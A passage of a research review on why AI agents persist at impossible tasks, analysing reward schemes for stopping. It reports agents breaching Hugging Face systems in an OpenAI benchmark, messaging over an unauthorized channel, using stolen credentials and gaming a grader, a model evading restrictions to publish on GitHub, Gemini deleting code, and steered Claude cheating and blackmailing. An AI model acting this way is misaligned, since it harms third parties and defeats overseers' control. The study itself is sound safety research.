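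Imitation may also account for much of a drop in abstention that seems to support the reward explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. One of the two, DeepSeek's version of Llama, learned to reason by imitating a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, rather than through its own reinforcement learning. However, DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so the smaller model could have copied a habit that rewards had created.

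A model might also continue because it can't tell that a task is hopeless. Kirichenko and colleagues favour this explanation and describe a "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty". But the models they tested often expressed uncertainty while reasoning and then gave a definite answer, which suggests otherwise. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't.

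Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning. The rest was often unnecessary, and the models tended to write more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The 83 people in the analysis took about equally long on both. In AgentAbstain, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 sent unauthorized $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing.

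This evidence counts against inability as the main cause when the problem is easy to see, but it is less informative about long tasks, where the problem may never become obvious. A reader can find a missing number by checking the question, but a programmer may be unsure after a hundred attempts whether a bug is fixable. An agent that keeps trying then may have overestimated *h*, its chance of success on the next attempt. Better training on when to report failure wouldn't necessarily correct that estimate.

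### Agents that stop too early

Fully trained agents also stop when they should continue, which is hard to explain if training has made them all generally reluctant to stop. In AgentAbstain, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 79.0% of the tasks it should have declined and 76.5% of those it should have carried out. It was the only one of the 17 models that was better at declining tasks than at carrying them out.

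Agents also sometimes stopped without saying so. In 17.8% of runs on tasks they should have declined, they avoided the harmful action but neither refused nor asked for clarification. The figure was 37.6% for Kimi K2.5, an open model. A pass/fail grader could encourage this failure to report.

Training can also teach a model to give up too readily. In experiments by Che and colleagues, penalties for wrong answers had this effect within ten training steps. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*λ*, an ideal model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 82% for a penalty of 4.5. The trained model abstained even when its chance of being right was above this threshold.

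According to the mathematical analysis in the same paper, this happens because the model shares parameters between questions. If each question had its own logit and the KL penalty were weak, training would converge to the right decision for each one. A model can therefore carry over either persistence or giving up, depending on its training tasks and how developers score them.

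## OpenAI's agents and the 198 unsolved tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, the agent must use a given flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a string called a flag. Many of the tasks were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some agents had budgets large enough to work for days. During the test, agents got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report attributes this to impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents that drew them away from their original goals.

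Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). The agents exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not authorized, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. If that percentage counts each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks, and an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

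Part of this gap arises because an agent that solves its task can submit the answer and end its run, so the agents still working a day later mostly have tasks they can't solve. But the gap also depends on stuck agents continuing to work, because agents that had reported failure and stopped would have had nothing to discuss.

According to the report's alignment chapter, agents rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, and their chance of acting out of bounds "could rise" with task difficulty and the amount of reasoning. OpenAI gave agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products allow, to measure the most its models could do. Because OpenAI chose these budgets, comparing agents across them is closer to an experiment than comparing agents on easy and hard tasks.

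A longer run also gives an agent more opportunities to try something out of bounds. With a constant 0.1% chance per step, an agent would do so at least once in about 10% of 100-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs. OpenAI says that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they worked, which suggests that the chance per step rose too. A higher rate at larger budgets could therefore come from either effect or both.

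### Impossible tasks that can still earn a reward

A task that no model has solved isn't necessarily impossible. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts its models had made at each of the 198 tasks. A model that solves a task on 1% of its attempts, for example, has about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row.

Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident independently. A footnote in their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), defines a task as impossible if the agent can't exploit the software through the specified flaw. Such a task can still have a recorded solution. The benchmark's creators included impossible tasks by accident, because it's often hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable.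 An estimated 30–40% of the target programs are impossible in this sense.

Applied to 898 tasks, that estimate would mean that between 269 and 359 couldn't be solved in the intended way, which is more than the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. If the estimate is right, OpenAI's models had produced correct answers to at least 71 of those tasks. This was possible because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, not how the agent found it.

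On an impossible task, premise 3 fails for an agent that uses only the permitted method. But it holds for an agent willing to cheat if the grader accepts a flag from any source, because that agent still has some chance of a reward.

OpenAI found rewards of this kind in training. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent searched its environment, changed the time by a method it wasn't supposed to use, and received a positive reward. When OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models had written during training, it found that such probing had increased over one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident.

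Removing tasks the agent never solves would not remove a task like this one, because the agent sometimes earns the reward. Under a pass/fail score, group-relative training would favour the workaround over an honest report that the setting is missing. It is unclear whether OpenAI's training worked this way, because the alignment chapter doesn't give the reward for honestly reporting failure.

OpenAI tries to repair broken training tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure, subtle setup errors and the scale of its training make it hard to guarantee that every task has an intended solution. In May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from files it couldn't open, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent reasoned about the task at length and tried unsuccessfully to get around the restriction. So some agents were already failing to give up during training, though one rollout can't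 show whether training was making this more common.

### Continuing after recognizing the problem

Wijk and colleagues call the main model in the incident a "highly-persistent internal model". A footnote says that the term is OpenAI's, so it is not independent confirmation that the model was persistent. The investigators could not run the model themselves, and the scope of their work did not include how its behaviour arose in training. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on this model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. That split doesn't show which model was more persistent, because it depends on how many agents OpenAI launched on each.

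The evidence comes from about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. Some agents clearly continued after concluding that their task was impossible. One worked out that the flaw it had to use could never reveal the flag, then asked other agents for ideas. About ten hours after the message channel opened, a second agent with the same task and a larger budget took over the first one's notes and went on to assign work to hundreds of others. Another agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

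These agents noticed the problem and kept going, much as the reasoning models in the tests identified missing information and then answered anyway. Other agents misjudged their chances. After Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, one attributed an error to an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover.

The agents were still doing most of this work to get a passing score. The investigators examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and found that 97 expressed an interest in the grader, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An AI model classified the reasoning, and the investigators did not check its labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, the agents' behaviour fits the incentive argument better than an aimless habit of carrying on.

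The transcripts also contain a slight parallel to 1a3orn's argument that agents trained without a user may learn never to stop. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to misconduct, and no agent tried to do so. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." But that agent was considering whether to report a security breach, not its own failure at the task.

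### How often the agents gave up

OpenAI's finding that agents rarely gave up is the most direct claim about persistence in either account, but the alignment chapter doesn't give a rate or define giving up. The term could mean reporting failure, submitting a guess or doing nothing until the agent's budget runs out, and each has different implications for the argument.

The independent investigators couldn't determine what share of agents persisted, because OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that used the main message channel. Roughly 1,200 agents used it, out of at least tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. An agent that gave up after an hour without finding the channel would not have turned up in that search.

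The ends of many runs are missing too. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents using the channel stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Nobody knows whether these agents would have reported failure, submitted an answer or used up their budgets. The investigators also did not look closely at what other agents submitted as their budgets ran out.

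Some agents did risk their own success by volunteering for experiments that might crash their runs or ruin their tasks but would give other agents information about the grader. One still had a very large budget and at first objected that ending its run would give up its chance of success. After other agents urged it to go ahead, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

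An agent that had learned never to stop should not have agreed to this. The ideal agent might have, because it is indifferent once neither option can earn a reward, and even a small benefit to others could be enough to make it agree. But the volunteers were still working towards the shared aim of passing scores, so their decisions are poor evidence that they would have stopped and told a person that the task was impossible.

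Another agent declined to take part in the attack because it judged the activity malicious. A second avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. These cases show that agents could refuse particular actions, which is different from giving up on a task. An agent could decline every forbidden method and still keep retrying a permitted one until its budget ran out.

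### A mistake about the grader

Many agents kept working after finding a flag that would have earned full marks, some of them for days. According to OpenAI's post on the incident, most of these agents had obtained the flag by cheating. They had also read the benchmark's public documentation, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include this check.

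These agents kept working partly because they wrongly expected the grader to reject the flag they could have submitted. If they had known that the flag was enough, they could have submitted it and finished, even if the reward for reporting failure had stayed at zero.

The incentive may still have mattered. If an agent expected to score zero both for reporting failure and for submitting the flag it already had, any chance of deceiving the grader made continuing look better. A reward for reporting an impossible task might have changed that. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the same model accurate information about the grader and run it on the same tasks with and without a reward for stopping. Neither account describes such a test.

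The agents also sent one another ideas, requests and assignments over the message channel. An agent that might have run out of ideas alone kept receiving new ones, and a new idea can raise *h* for a stuck agent, much as a restart can. Agents on the channel may therefore have persisted longer than they would have alone.

### Earlier models that stopped

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) compares earlier models with an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. When earlier models ran into the limits of their environment, they would stop and return to the user, but the internal model "often kept trying". The post doesn't identify it as the model behind the Hugging Face incident.

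In one case, OpenAI asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions said to submit results publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions that blocked it, then made the public submission. Earlier models had given up on that step.

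This supports a broader version of premise 5 than the ExploitGym test does, because the model was already working inside the company for people it could have returned to. But the comparison isn't controlled. The earlier models had also failed to find a way past the restrictions, so they may have stopped because they were less capable. A stronger model is more likely to succeed on each attempt, so it has more to gain from trying again when attempts carry no penalty.

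OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long rollouts. Training a model to remember them kept its behaviour within bounds for longer. An agent that has forgotten a restriction has less reason to stop at it, so some apparent persistence may be forgetfulness. OpenAI designed the model to work for long periods, so it may also have encouraged persistence deliberately. The post doesn't describe how the model's training differed from that of earlier models.

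### Production prompts and the missing measurement

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's products. These prompts encourage agents to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, so the result shows that this behavior depends heavily on the agent's instructions.

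It doesn't show that the agents gave up any sooner. An agent that obeys the product prompt could still use its whole budget on permitted attempts at an impossible task. Chen and colleagues counted such runs, but OpenAI reports no comparable figure for its production setup.

On August 8, before either account of the incident was published, the software developer Willison (2026) commented on an earlier timeline from OpenAI. He suspected that the key to the behaviour was a new model's training by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. The July runs turned out to be evaluations, but OpenAI traced related behaviour to training runs in May and found that rewards had reinforced some of it.

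OpenAI tracked out-of-bounds probing and unauthorized communication over training. To test premise 4, it would need to track how often the model honestly reported failure on impossible tasks, from the start of reinforcement learning to the end, and publish the reward those reports received. It may be able to track the reports with data it already has, since it has reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs in millions of rollouts. Its plan to reward agents for stopping safely suggests that it thinks the reward is part of the problem, but the plan is weak evidence about the cause.

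## Persistence and despairing output

Some models that keep failing at a task begin to insult themselves, and the best-known cases involve Google's Gemini. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* reported that in June 2025 a user posted a screenshot in which Gemini, unable to solve a coding problem, wrote "I quit" and said it was deleting the project. According to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'*, it then deleted the code files it had created. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* describes another case, in which Gemini failed to fix a bug, called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family and all possible universes, then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

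Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product for Google's AI Studio, attributed this to an "annoying infinite looping bug" that the company was working to fix, and gave no further detail. A looping bug could explain why Gemini repeated a sentence 86 times, but not why the sentence was self-reproach or why Gemini quit and deleted its work.

### How training might reinforce desperation

Reinforcement learning may strengthen internal states that resemble desperation, according to *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*. Developers favour training tasks that the model usually fails, so even a successful rollout often contains many failures. If a desperation-like state is active during those failures, and training reinforces whatever led to the success, it may reinforce that state too.

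1a3orn uses this argument to explain cheating rather than despairing text. If the state makes models cheat, a model could become more likely to cheat even if no cheat earned a reward in training. The essay cites *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, in which researchers collected answers from a model that was allowed to tailor its code to faulty tests. They removed the answers that did so, then trained a model on the rest without giving it that permission. The trained model still cheated far more often than the original.

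But that experiment trained a model on a fixed set of examples, which makes everything in them more likely. In group-relative training, the advantages in each group add up to zero, so despairing remarks that appear equally in every rollout get no net reinforcement. Averaged over many groups, training directly reinforces such remarks only if rollouts that contain them succeed more often than comparable rollouts that don't.

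Training could still strengthen a desperation-like state indirectly. If such a state exists and makes the model more likely to carry on after a failure, training that rewards carrying on could also strengthen whatever produces the state.

Some evidence suggests that distress-like text occurs during training. *Answer Thrashing*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes training episodes in which the model repeatedly wrote the wrong word, recognized the mistake and expressed frustration. The model usually recovered, but occasionally gave up and returned an empty answer. The summary doesn't show whether training made these episodes more or less common.

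### Anthropic's emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion-related patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character experiencing that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the concept of that emotion.

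The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the reported dose rose to dangerous levels, although the rest of the message stayed the same. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that such results do not imply that the model has any subjective experience. The vectors also mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current passage, so they don't show a lasting mood.

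Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, describes one test that used coding tasks the model couldn't solve legitimately. In one task, the model had to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector was weakly active during the first attempt and rose after each failure. It peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would work only on the test cases, then fell once the shortcut had passed the tests.

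The researchers then steered the model by changing its activations along a vector while it worked. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating on similar tasks, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" raised the rate of cheating from 5% to 70%, and the rate at which the model blackmailed someone in a fictional company from 22% to 72%. The blackmail tests used an early version of the model, and the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

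In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a desperation-like signal accompanies repeated failure, and strengthening it can cause cheating. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning strengthens the signal. According to Anthropic, the emotion vectors come from pretraining, the initial training on mostly human-written text, and later training changes how strongly they activate. In this model, later training made "gloomy" and "broody" more active and "exasperated" less active. This gives the essay mixed support, and the changes can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone because later training includes other methods. The coding experiments measured cheating, not how many attempts the model would make before stopping.

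The signal may reflect the model's situation rather than an emotion. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that people describe situations such as having no options left in emotional language, so the vectors may partly capture how the model represents those situations. In one case, as Claude Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable, the "desperate" vector rose during genuine attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial approach. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

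On this reading, having no legitimate way forward causes both the signal and the cheating. Steering with the "desperate" vector can still change behaviour because the vector overlaps with the model's representation of the situation, but making the model sound calmer might leave the cheating in place. Peiris proposes checking whether internal features associated with cheating become active before the vector rises. If they do, or if both rise together, desperation is more likely to be a by-product than a cause.

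Reading an emotion from activations is also weaker evidence than changing behaviour by steering. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story test using only a fixed list of numbers for each word, averaged over the story. This method identified the right emotion from twelve options 41–51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) accepts that Claude has learned to represent emotion concepts, but argues that these representations do not reorganize its processing as emotions do in people.

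### Repeated rejection in Gemma

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) measured despairing text directly. They gave nine models impossible number puzzles, factual and opinion questions, and ordinary user requests, then rejected the answers over three to eight turns. They collected 4,000 responses per model, and another language model rated the frustration in each from 0 to 10, where 10 meant an incoherent breakdown. When a second model rated a sample of 260 responses, 78% of its scores were within one point of the first model's.

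In the eight-turn conversations, the average score of Google's open model Gemma 27B rose from 1.5 at the first turn to 5.5 at the eighth. By then, over 70% of its responses scored at least 5, compared with under 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

Rejection seems to cause much of this. In a forum post also called *Gemma Needs Help*, the researchers report that replacing rejections with neutral replies such as "Ok" reduced frustration to nearly zero, even on impossible puzzles. Hiding the model's earlier answers also reduced frustration substantially, which suggests that despairing text makes more despairing text likely. This could help explain why a model keeps reproaching itself.

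The user's replies made a difference, which suggests that failure alone didn't cause the despair. But "Ok" could imply that the user accepts the answer, so this test doesn't completely separate failure from feedback. Jhaveri and colleagues found a weaker contrast on impossible puzzles. After seven rejections, the same Gemma model scored 5.83, compared with 3.08 in matched conversations designed not to frustrate it. On ordinary requests, four rejections raised the score from 0.33 to 4.58. Being stuck on a puzzle may therefore produce some frustrated language without any rejection.

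Soligo and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They had versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue the same partial answers and measured the frustration in the continuations. The three families behaved similarly before post-training, which then increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. When continuing puzzle answers that opened neutrally, Gemma produced highly frustrated text 2% of the time before post-training and 6% after, compared with 0% for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo models.

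This places the difference in post-training but doesn't identify which part. Some readers of the post suspected that Google trains its models too strongly to please users, so that repeated rejection affects them unusually strongly. The researchers didn't have the training details needed to test this, and the incentive to keep working could also have contributed.

However, they removed most of the despairing output without changing any reward for stopping. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one of two answers, on 280 pairs of frustrated and calm responses to number puzzles. Across all tests, highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%. Training the model to imitate 650 calm responses didn't work.

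After the successful fix, Gemma did as well as before on competition maths, so the despair wasn't helping it solve hard problems. The researchers did not measure how many attempts it would make before stopping. Even after the fix, when they started the model partway through an extremely frustrated response, 38% of its continuations still scored at least 5.

To produce the calm responses, the researchers added reassurance to the prompts. In three-turn conversations, this cut the average frustration score from 4.3 to 2. In one message, they told the model that finding a solution and proving the puzzle impossible would both be wins, which is close to promising a reward for justified stopping. But they also told it to stay calm, so the result doesn't show which part helped.

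### Despair without persistence, and persistence without despair

A zero reward for stopping is a reason to expect an agent to keep working, but not to expect it to sound calm or desperate, because a pass/fail grader doesn't score tone. Two rollouts that submit the same working fix get the same score, even if one is full of apologies.

Models can persist or give up, with or without expressing despair. Gemma announced "one final, utterly desperate attempt", while Gemini expressed despair and quit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 calmly told a user that further rejections would not change its answer. When Anthropic strengthened the same model's "desperate" vector, it sometimes cheated with composed, methodical reasoning. When Anthropic instead weakened the "calm" vector, the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters.

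Gemini's "I quit" is hard to reconcile with a general tendency never to stop. It is compatible with a narrower habit of persisting only when nobody can take the problem back, since Gemini was talking to a user. But training on solvable tasks with a pass/fail score should discourage deleting the project, because deleting code that might still be fixable gives up any remaining chance of success.

Differences between developers also suggest that the incentive is not a complete explanation. Outcome-based training is common across the industry, yet only Google's models showed frequent despair in these tests. Perhaps every developer's training creates some pressure towards despair, and most developers train the despairing language away. In that case, something other than the incentive would still determine which models sound desperate.

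This doesn't refute 1a3orn, whose argument is about internal states that may never appear in the text. Jhaveri and colleagues found that Gemma's internal signals were more informative than its tone. They gave the model seven rejections or seven neutral replies, then a chance to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key, falsely claiming success or quitting. It misbehaved 65% of the time after rejections and 49% after neutral replies. Almost all the increase came from opening the answer key, so rejection made the model cheat more without making it much more likely to quit.

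Internal readings of frustration and desperation predicted this misbehaviour, but the frustration visible in the text did not. However, steering Gemma towards desperation slightly reduced misbehaviour, by about as much as steering it in a random direction. The researchers changed the activations only slightly, so this is weak evidence that desperation doesn't cause cheating in Gemma. The evidence that desperation does cause misbehaviour therefore comes mainly from the Claude experiments.

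### An experiment that could separate the causes

The incentive to keep trying, learned style and repeated rejection could each contribute to despairing output. To separate their effects, researchers could make two copies of an open model before reinforcement learning, then train one to imitate calm solutions to hard problems and the other to imitate the same solutions with self-reproach added.

The researchers would then use reinforcement learning to train two versions of each copy on the same tasks. One version would receive only a pass/fail score. The other would be rewarded for honestly reporting failure and lose a little for each attempt, so that stopping early sometimes scores higher. They would test the four resulting models on new impossible tasks. After each failure, a model would receive a rejection from a user, a neutral reply or just the output of a failed test.

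The researchers would record the number of attempts before stopping and the frustration in the text as separate measures. If the incentive causes despair, the models trained with the pass/fail score should sound more frustrated, even if they learned a calm style and receive only neutral replies. If style is the main cause, frustration should depend on the solutions that the models imitated. If rejection is the main cause, all four models should sound more frustrated when their attempts are rejected, and neutral replies should remove most of the difference.

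A model that makes more attempts also sees more failures, and that alone could make it sound more frustrated. To control for this, the researchers could give all four models the same histories of failed attempts and compare what each writes next. Jhaveri and colleagues did this with Gemma and fine-tuned copies of it. From the same starting point, the copies wrote calmer replies and misbehaved less than the original, so their improvement didn't come only from having written calmer text earlier in the conversation.

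The researchers would also need to save the models at several points during reinforcement learning, because the imitated style could fade or grow stronger. OLMo would be a good candidate, since versions of it are available from several stages of training. Soligo and colleagues suggest studying which parts of its post-training suppress expressions of distress.

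## Reward schemes that pay for stopping

If agents keep trying because giving up earns no reward, rewarding it should make them give up more often. Several research groups have tested this on models that answer one question at a time. Changing the rewards changed how often the models abstained, and some models stopped answering altogether. The results are less informative about agents working on long tasks, which have a different stopping rule.

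### The threshold for a single answer

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −*w* and an abstention scores *b*. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth

*p* − (1 − *p*)*w* = *p*(1 + *w*) − *w*

on average. The model should abstain when this is less than *b*, which happens when

***p* < (*b* + *w*)/(1 + *w*).**

The ternary reward in *TruthRL* has *w* = 1 and *b* = 0, so its threshold is 0.5. Under a bare pass/fail score the threshold is 0, and the model should always guess. Rewarding abstention has the same effect as increasing the penalty for wrong answers. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that any *b* and *w* are equivalent to a penalty of (*w* + *b*)/(1 − *b*) with no reward for abstaining. For example, if wrong answers have no penalty, a reward of 0.2 for abstaining is equivalent to a penalty of 0.25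 for a wrong answer.

A model that answers a single question wrongly loses the reward *b* for stopping, but an agent on a long task can still collect *b* by stopping after a failed attempt. If every attempt counts as a submission, so that each failure incurs the penalty *w*, another attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above *w*/(1 − *b* + *w*).

| Score for a wrong answer | Score for abstaining or stopping | Abstain on a single question if *p* is below | Stop a long task if the next attempt's chance is below |
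|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| −1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 0.3 | 65% | 59% |
| −4.5 | 0 | 82% | 82% |

In the second row, the same reward that makes a model decline hard questions gives an agent no reason to stop while it has any chance of success left. Penalties avoid this problem only if every failed attempt incurs one. For a coding agent that submits once, the single-answer threshold determines whether it submits the code it has at the deadline or reports failure. If its patch has a 40% chance of passing, the agent should submit it under a pass/fail score and report failure under the ternary reward.

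### How models respond to a larger reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied only the reward for "I don't know". They used GRPO to train two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct | Granite: abstained | Qwen: correct | Qwen: abstained |
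|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

Both models abstained more as the reward rose, and the formula helps explain why they differed so much. A model that couldn't tell easy questions from hard ones would switch from always answering to always abstaining once the threshold passed its average accuracy. Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, and its abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% as the threshold went from 37.5% to 50%. Qwen's accuracy was 67.5%, just above the highest threshold in the table, and its abstention rate never made a similar jump.

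Both models could tell the questions apart to some extent. At a reward of 0.3, Qwen was right on about 82% of the questions it still answered. But the test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be noise.

A reward for stopping works only if the model already stops sometimes, as with the search agent that began with imitation. On open-ended maths problems, Granite declined 0.03% of questions before training and 0% after training with an abstention reward of −0.25. Jha and colleagues then trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After subsequent reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of questions, even though the abstention reward was lower, at −0.5.

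Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tried to predict in advance which payoffs would make a model give up attempting. Their main example is a model that has to judge whether a program is correct. If it calls the program buggy, it must provide an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm this. If it calls the program correct, the checker can't confirm that. The reward pays *r* for an attempt that the checker accepts, *b* for the unchecked verdict and 0 for a failed attempt. With a probability *p* that an attempt succeeds, attempting is better on average when *pr* > *b*, or

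***r*/*b* > 1/*p*.**

In the abstention experiment, "I don't know" is the unchecked verdict and an answer is the attempt. The paper calls the share of problems the model answers "honesty", although most research on abstention would count admitting ignorance as the honest response. Setting *r* to 1 and *w* to 0 gives the single-answer threshold again, with abstention favoured when *p* is below *b*. Qwen2.5-1.5B was correct on 70.1% of the training problems it answered, so it should keep answering if *b* is below about 0.70.

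Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions, four with logic puzzles, two with code and one with abstention on grade-school maths. They counted a run as collapsed if the model attempted at most 20% of the test items. No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 collapsed. Below 1, models usually collapsed, but some didn't, because *p* can rise during training.

The researchers call this a race, in which unchecked verdicts crowd out attempts while practice makes the remaining attempts more successful. At a ratio of 0.95 on one logic task, four runs first shifted towards unchecked verdicts, then recovered and attempted 68–85% of items. In a control that rewarded attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate, improving did not increase the reward, and all runs collapsed. The effect of a reward for stopping could therefore depend on whether it is introduced before or after the agent has learned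 to solve the tasks.

Bottman and Oblomkov used this to design a training schedule that first favours attempts heavily and then cuts the ratio to its target. On a harder logic task, three runs with this schedule still attempted at least 67% of items at a ratio of 0.92. Runs that started at that ratio fell to 4–15% and reached at most 47% after 160 steps.

Too large a reward for the checked verdict also led the two code models to misjudge correct programs. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% of them correct. A large reward for proving that a task is broken could similarly make an agent report faults in tasks that work.

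### Collapse into constant abstention

Rewards meant to encourage occasional abstention can make a model abstain on everything. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, with the same ternary reward as *TruthRL*. The share of correct answers dropped early in training. With 64 questions per training step, it kept dropping until the model abstained on every question, which left the algorithm nothing to learn from.

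Gao and colleagues traced this to groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions, which were the most common of the groups that affect abstention. These groups always reinforce abstaining. If one of eight responses abstains and the other seven are wrong, the abstention gets an advantage of 2.65 whether its score is higher by 1 or by 0.01, because the algorithm divides by the spread of the group's scores. Early in training, the models fail many questions that they could later learn to answer, but they may have stopped trying by then.

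The KL penalty doesn't stop the model from drifting towards never answering because, as Che and colleagues showed, the penalty's pull fades together with the reward gradient. As answers become rare, the drift slows but continues, with almost nothing pulling the model back. A KL penalty computed in the opposite direction would resist the drift, because it grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero, but standard training doesn't use it.

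According to their analysis, collapse requires three conditions:

- answering every question loses points on average;
- the decision to answer depends on parameters that all questions share;
- abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

When Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B under these conditions, its median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In their single run, the 7-billion-parameter version also stopped answering within ten steps, but it started again after more than 6,000 steps.

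The training curve can show steady improvement while the model becomes useless. A model that loses points by answering everything has a negative average reward, and abstaining on everything raises that average to 0. Discarding the groups in which every response abstains doesn't help. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the reward's expected effect per sampled rollout unchanged.

They also found that group normalization can change the intended confidence threshold for answering. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one answers. The answer gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, even if the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5. The threshold in such groups is therefore 50% instead of the intended 82%, and training encourages answers that the scoring rule was designed to prevent. Raising the penalty to make a model more cautious may thus have no effect once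 answers are rare.

These results seem to conflict with *TruthRL*, where the ternary reward raised abstention without a collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that answering everything may not have lost points on *TruthRL*'s training data. This is plausible for the models that had documents to consult, since Llama answered about 60% of the questions correctly after training with the binary reward. On NaturalQuestions, Llama answered only 38.7% correctly before training, so answering everything would have lost points.

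### Rewards that depend on the model's success

One way to prevent collapse is to reward abstaining only on questions that the model can't answer. Gao and colleagues use the group of eight responses to estimate whether the model can answer a question. If any response is correct, correct answers score +1 while abstentions and wrong answers both score −1. If none is correct, abstentions score +1 and wrong answers score −1.

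This lowers the threshold below which abstaining has a higher expected score than answering. While the model still answers nearly every time, abstaining earns +1 only if the other seven responses all fail, so the chance of a correct answer must be below about 20% for abstaining to be the better choice.

Training also has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a pass/fail score, which gives abstentions no advantage in groups without a correct answer. In the second, every question uses the new reward. The table shows results on NaturalQuestions.

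| Training | Llama: correct | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
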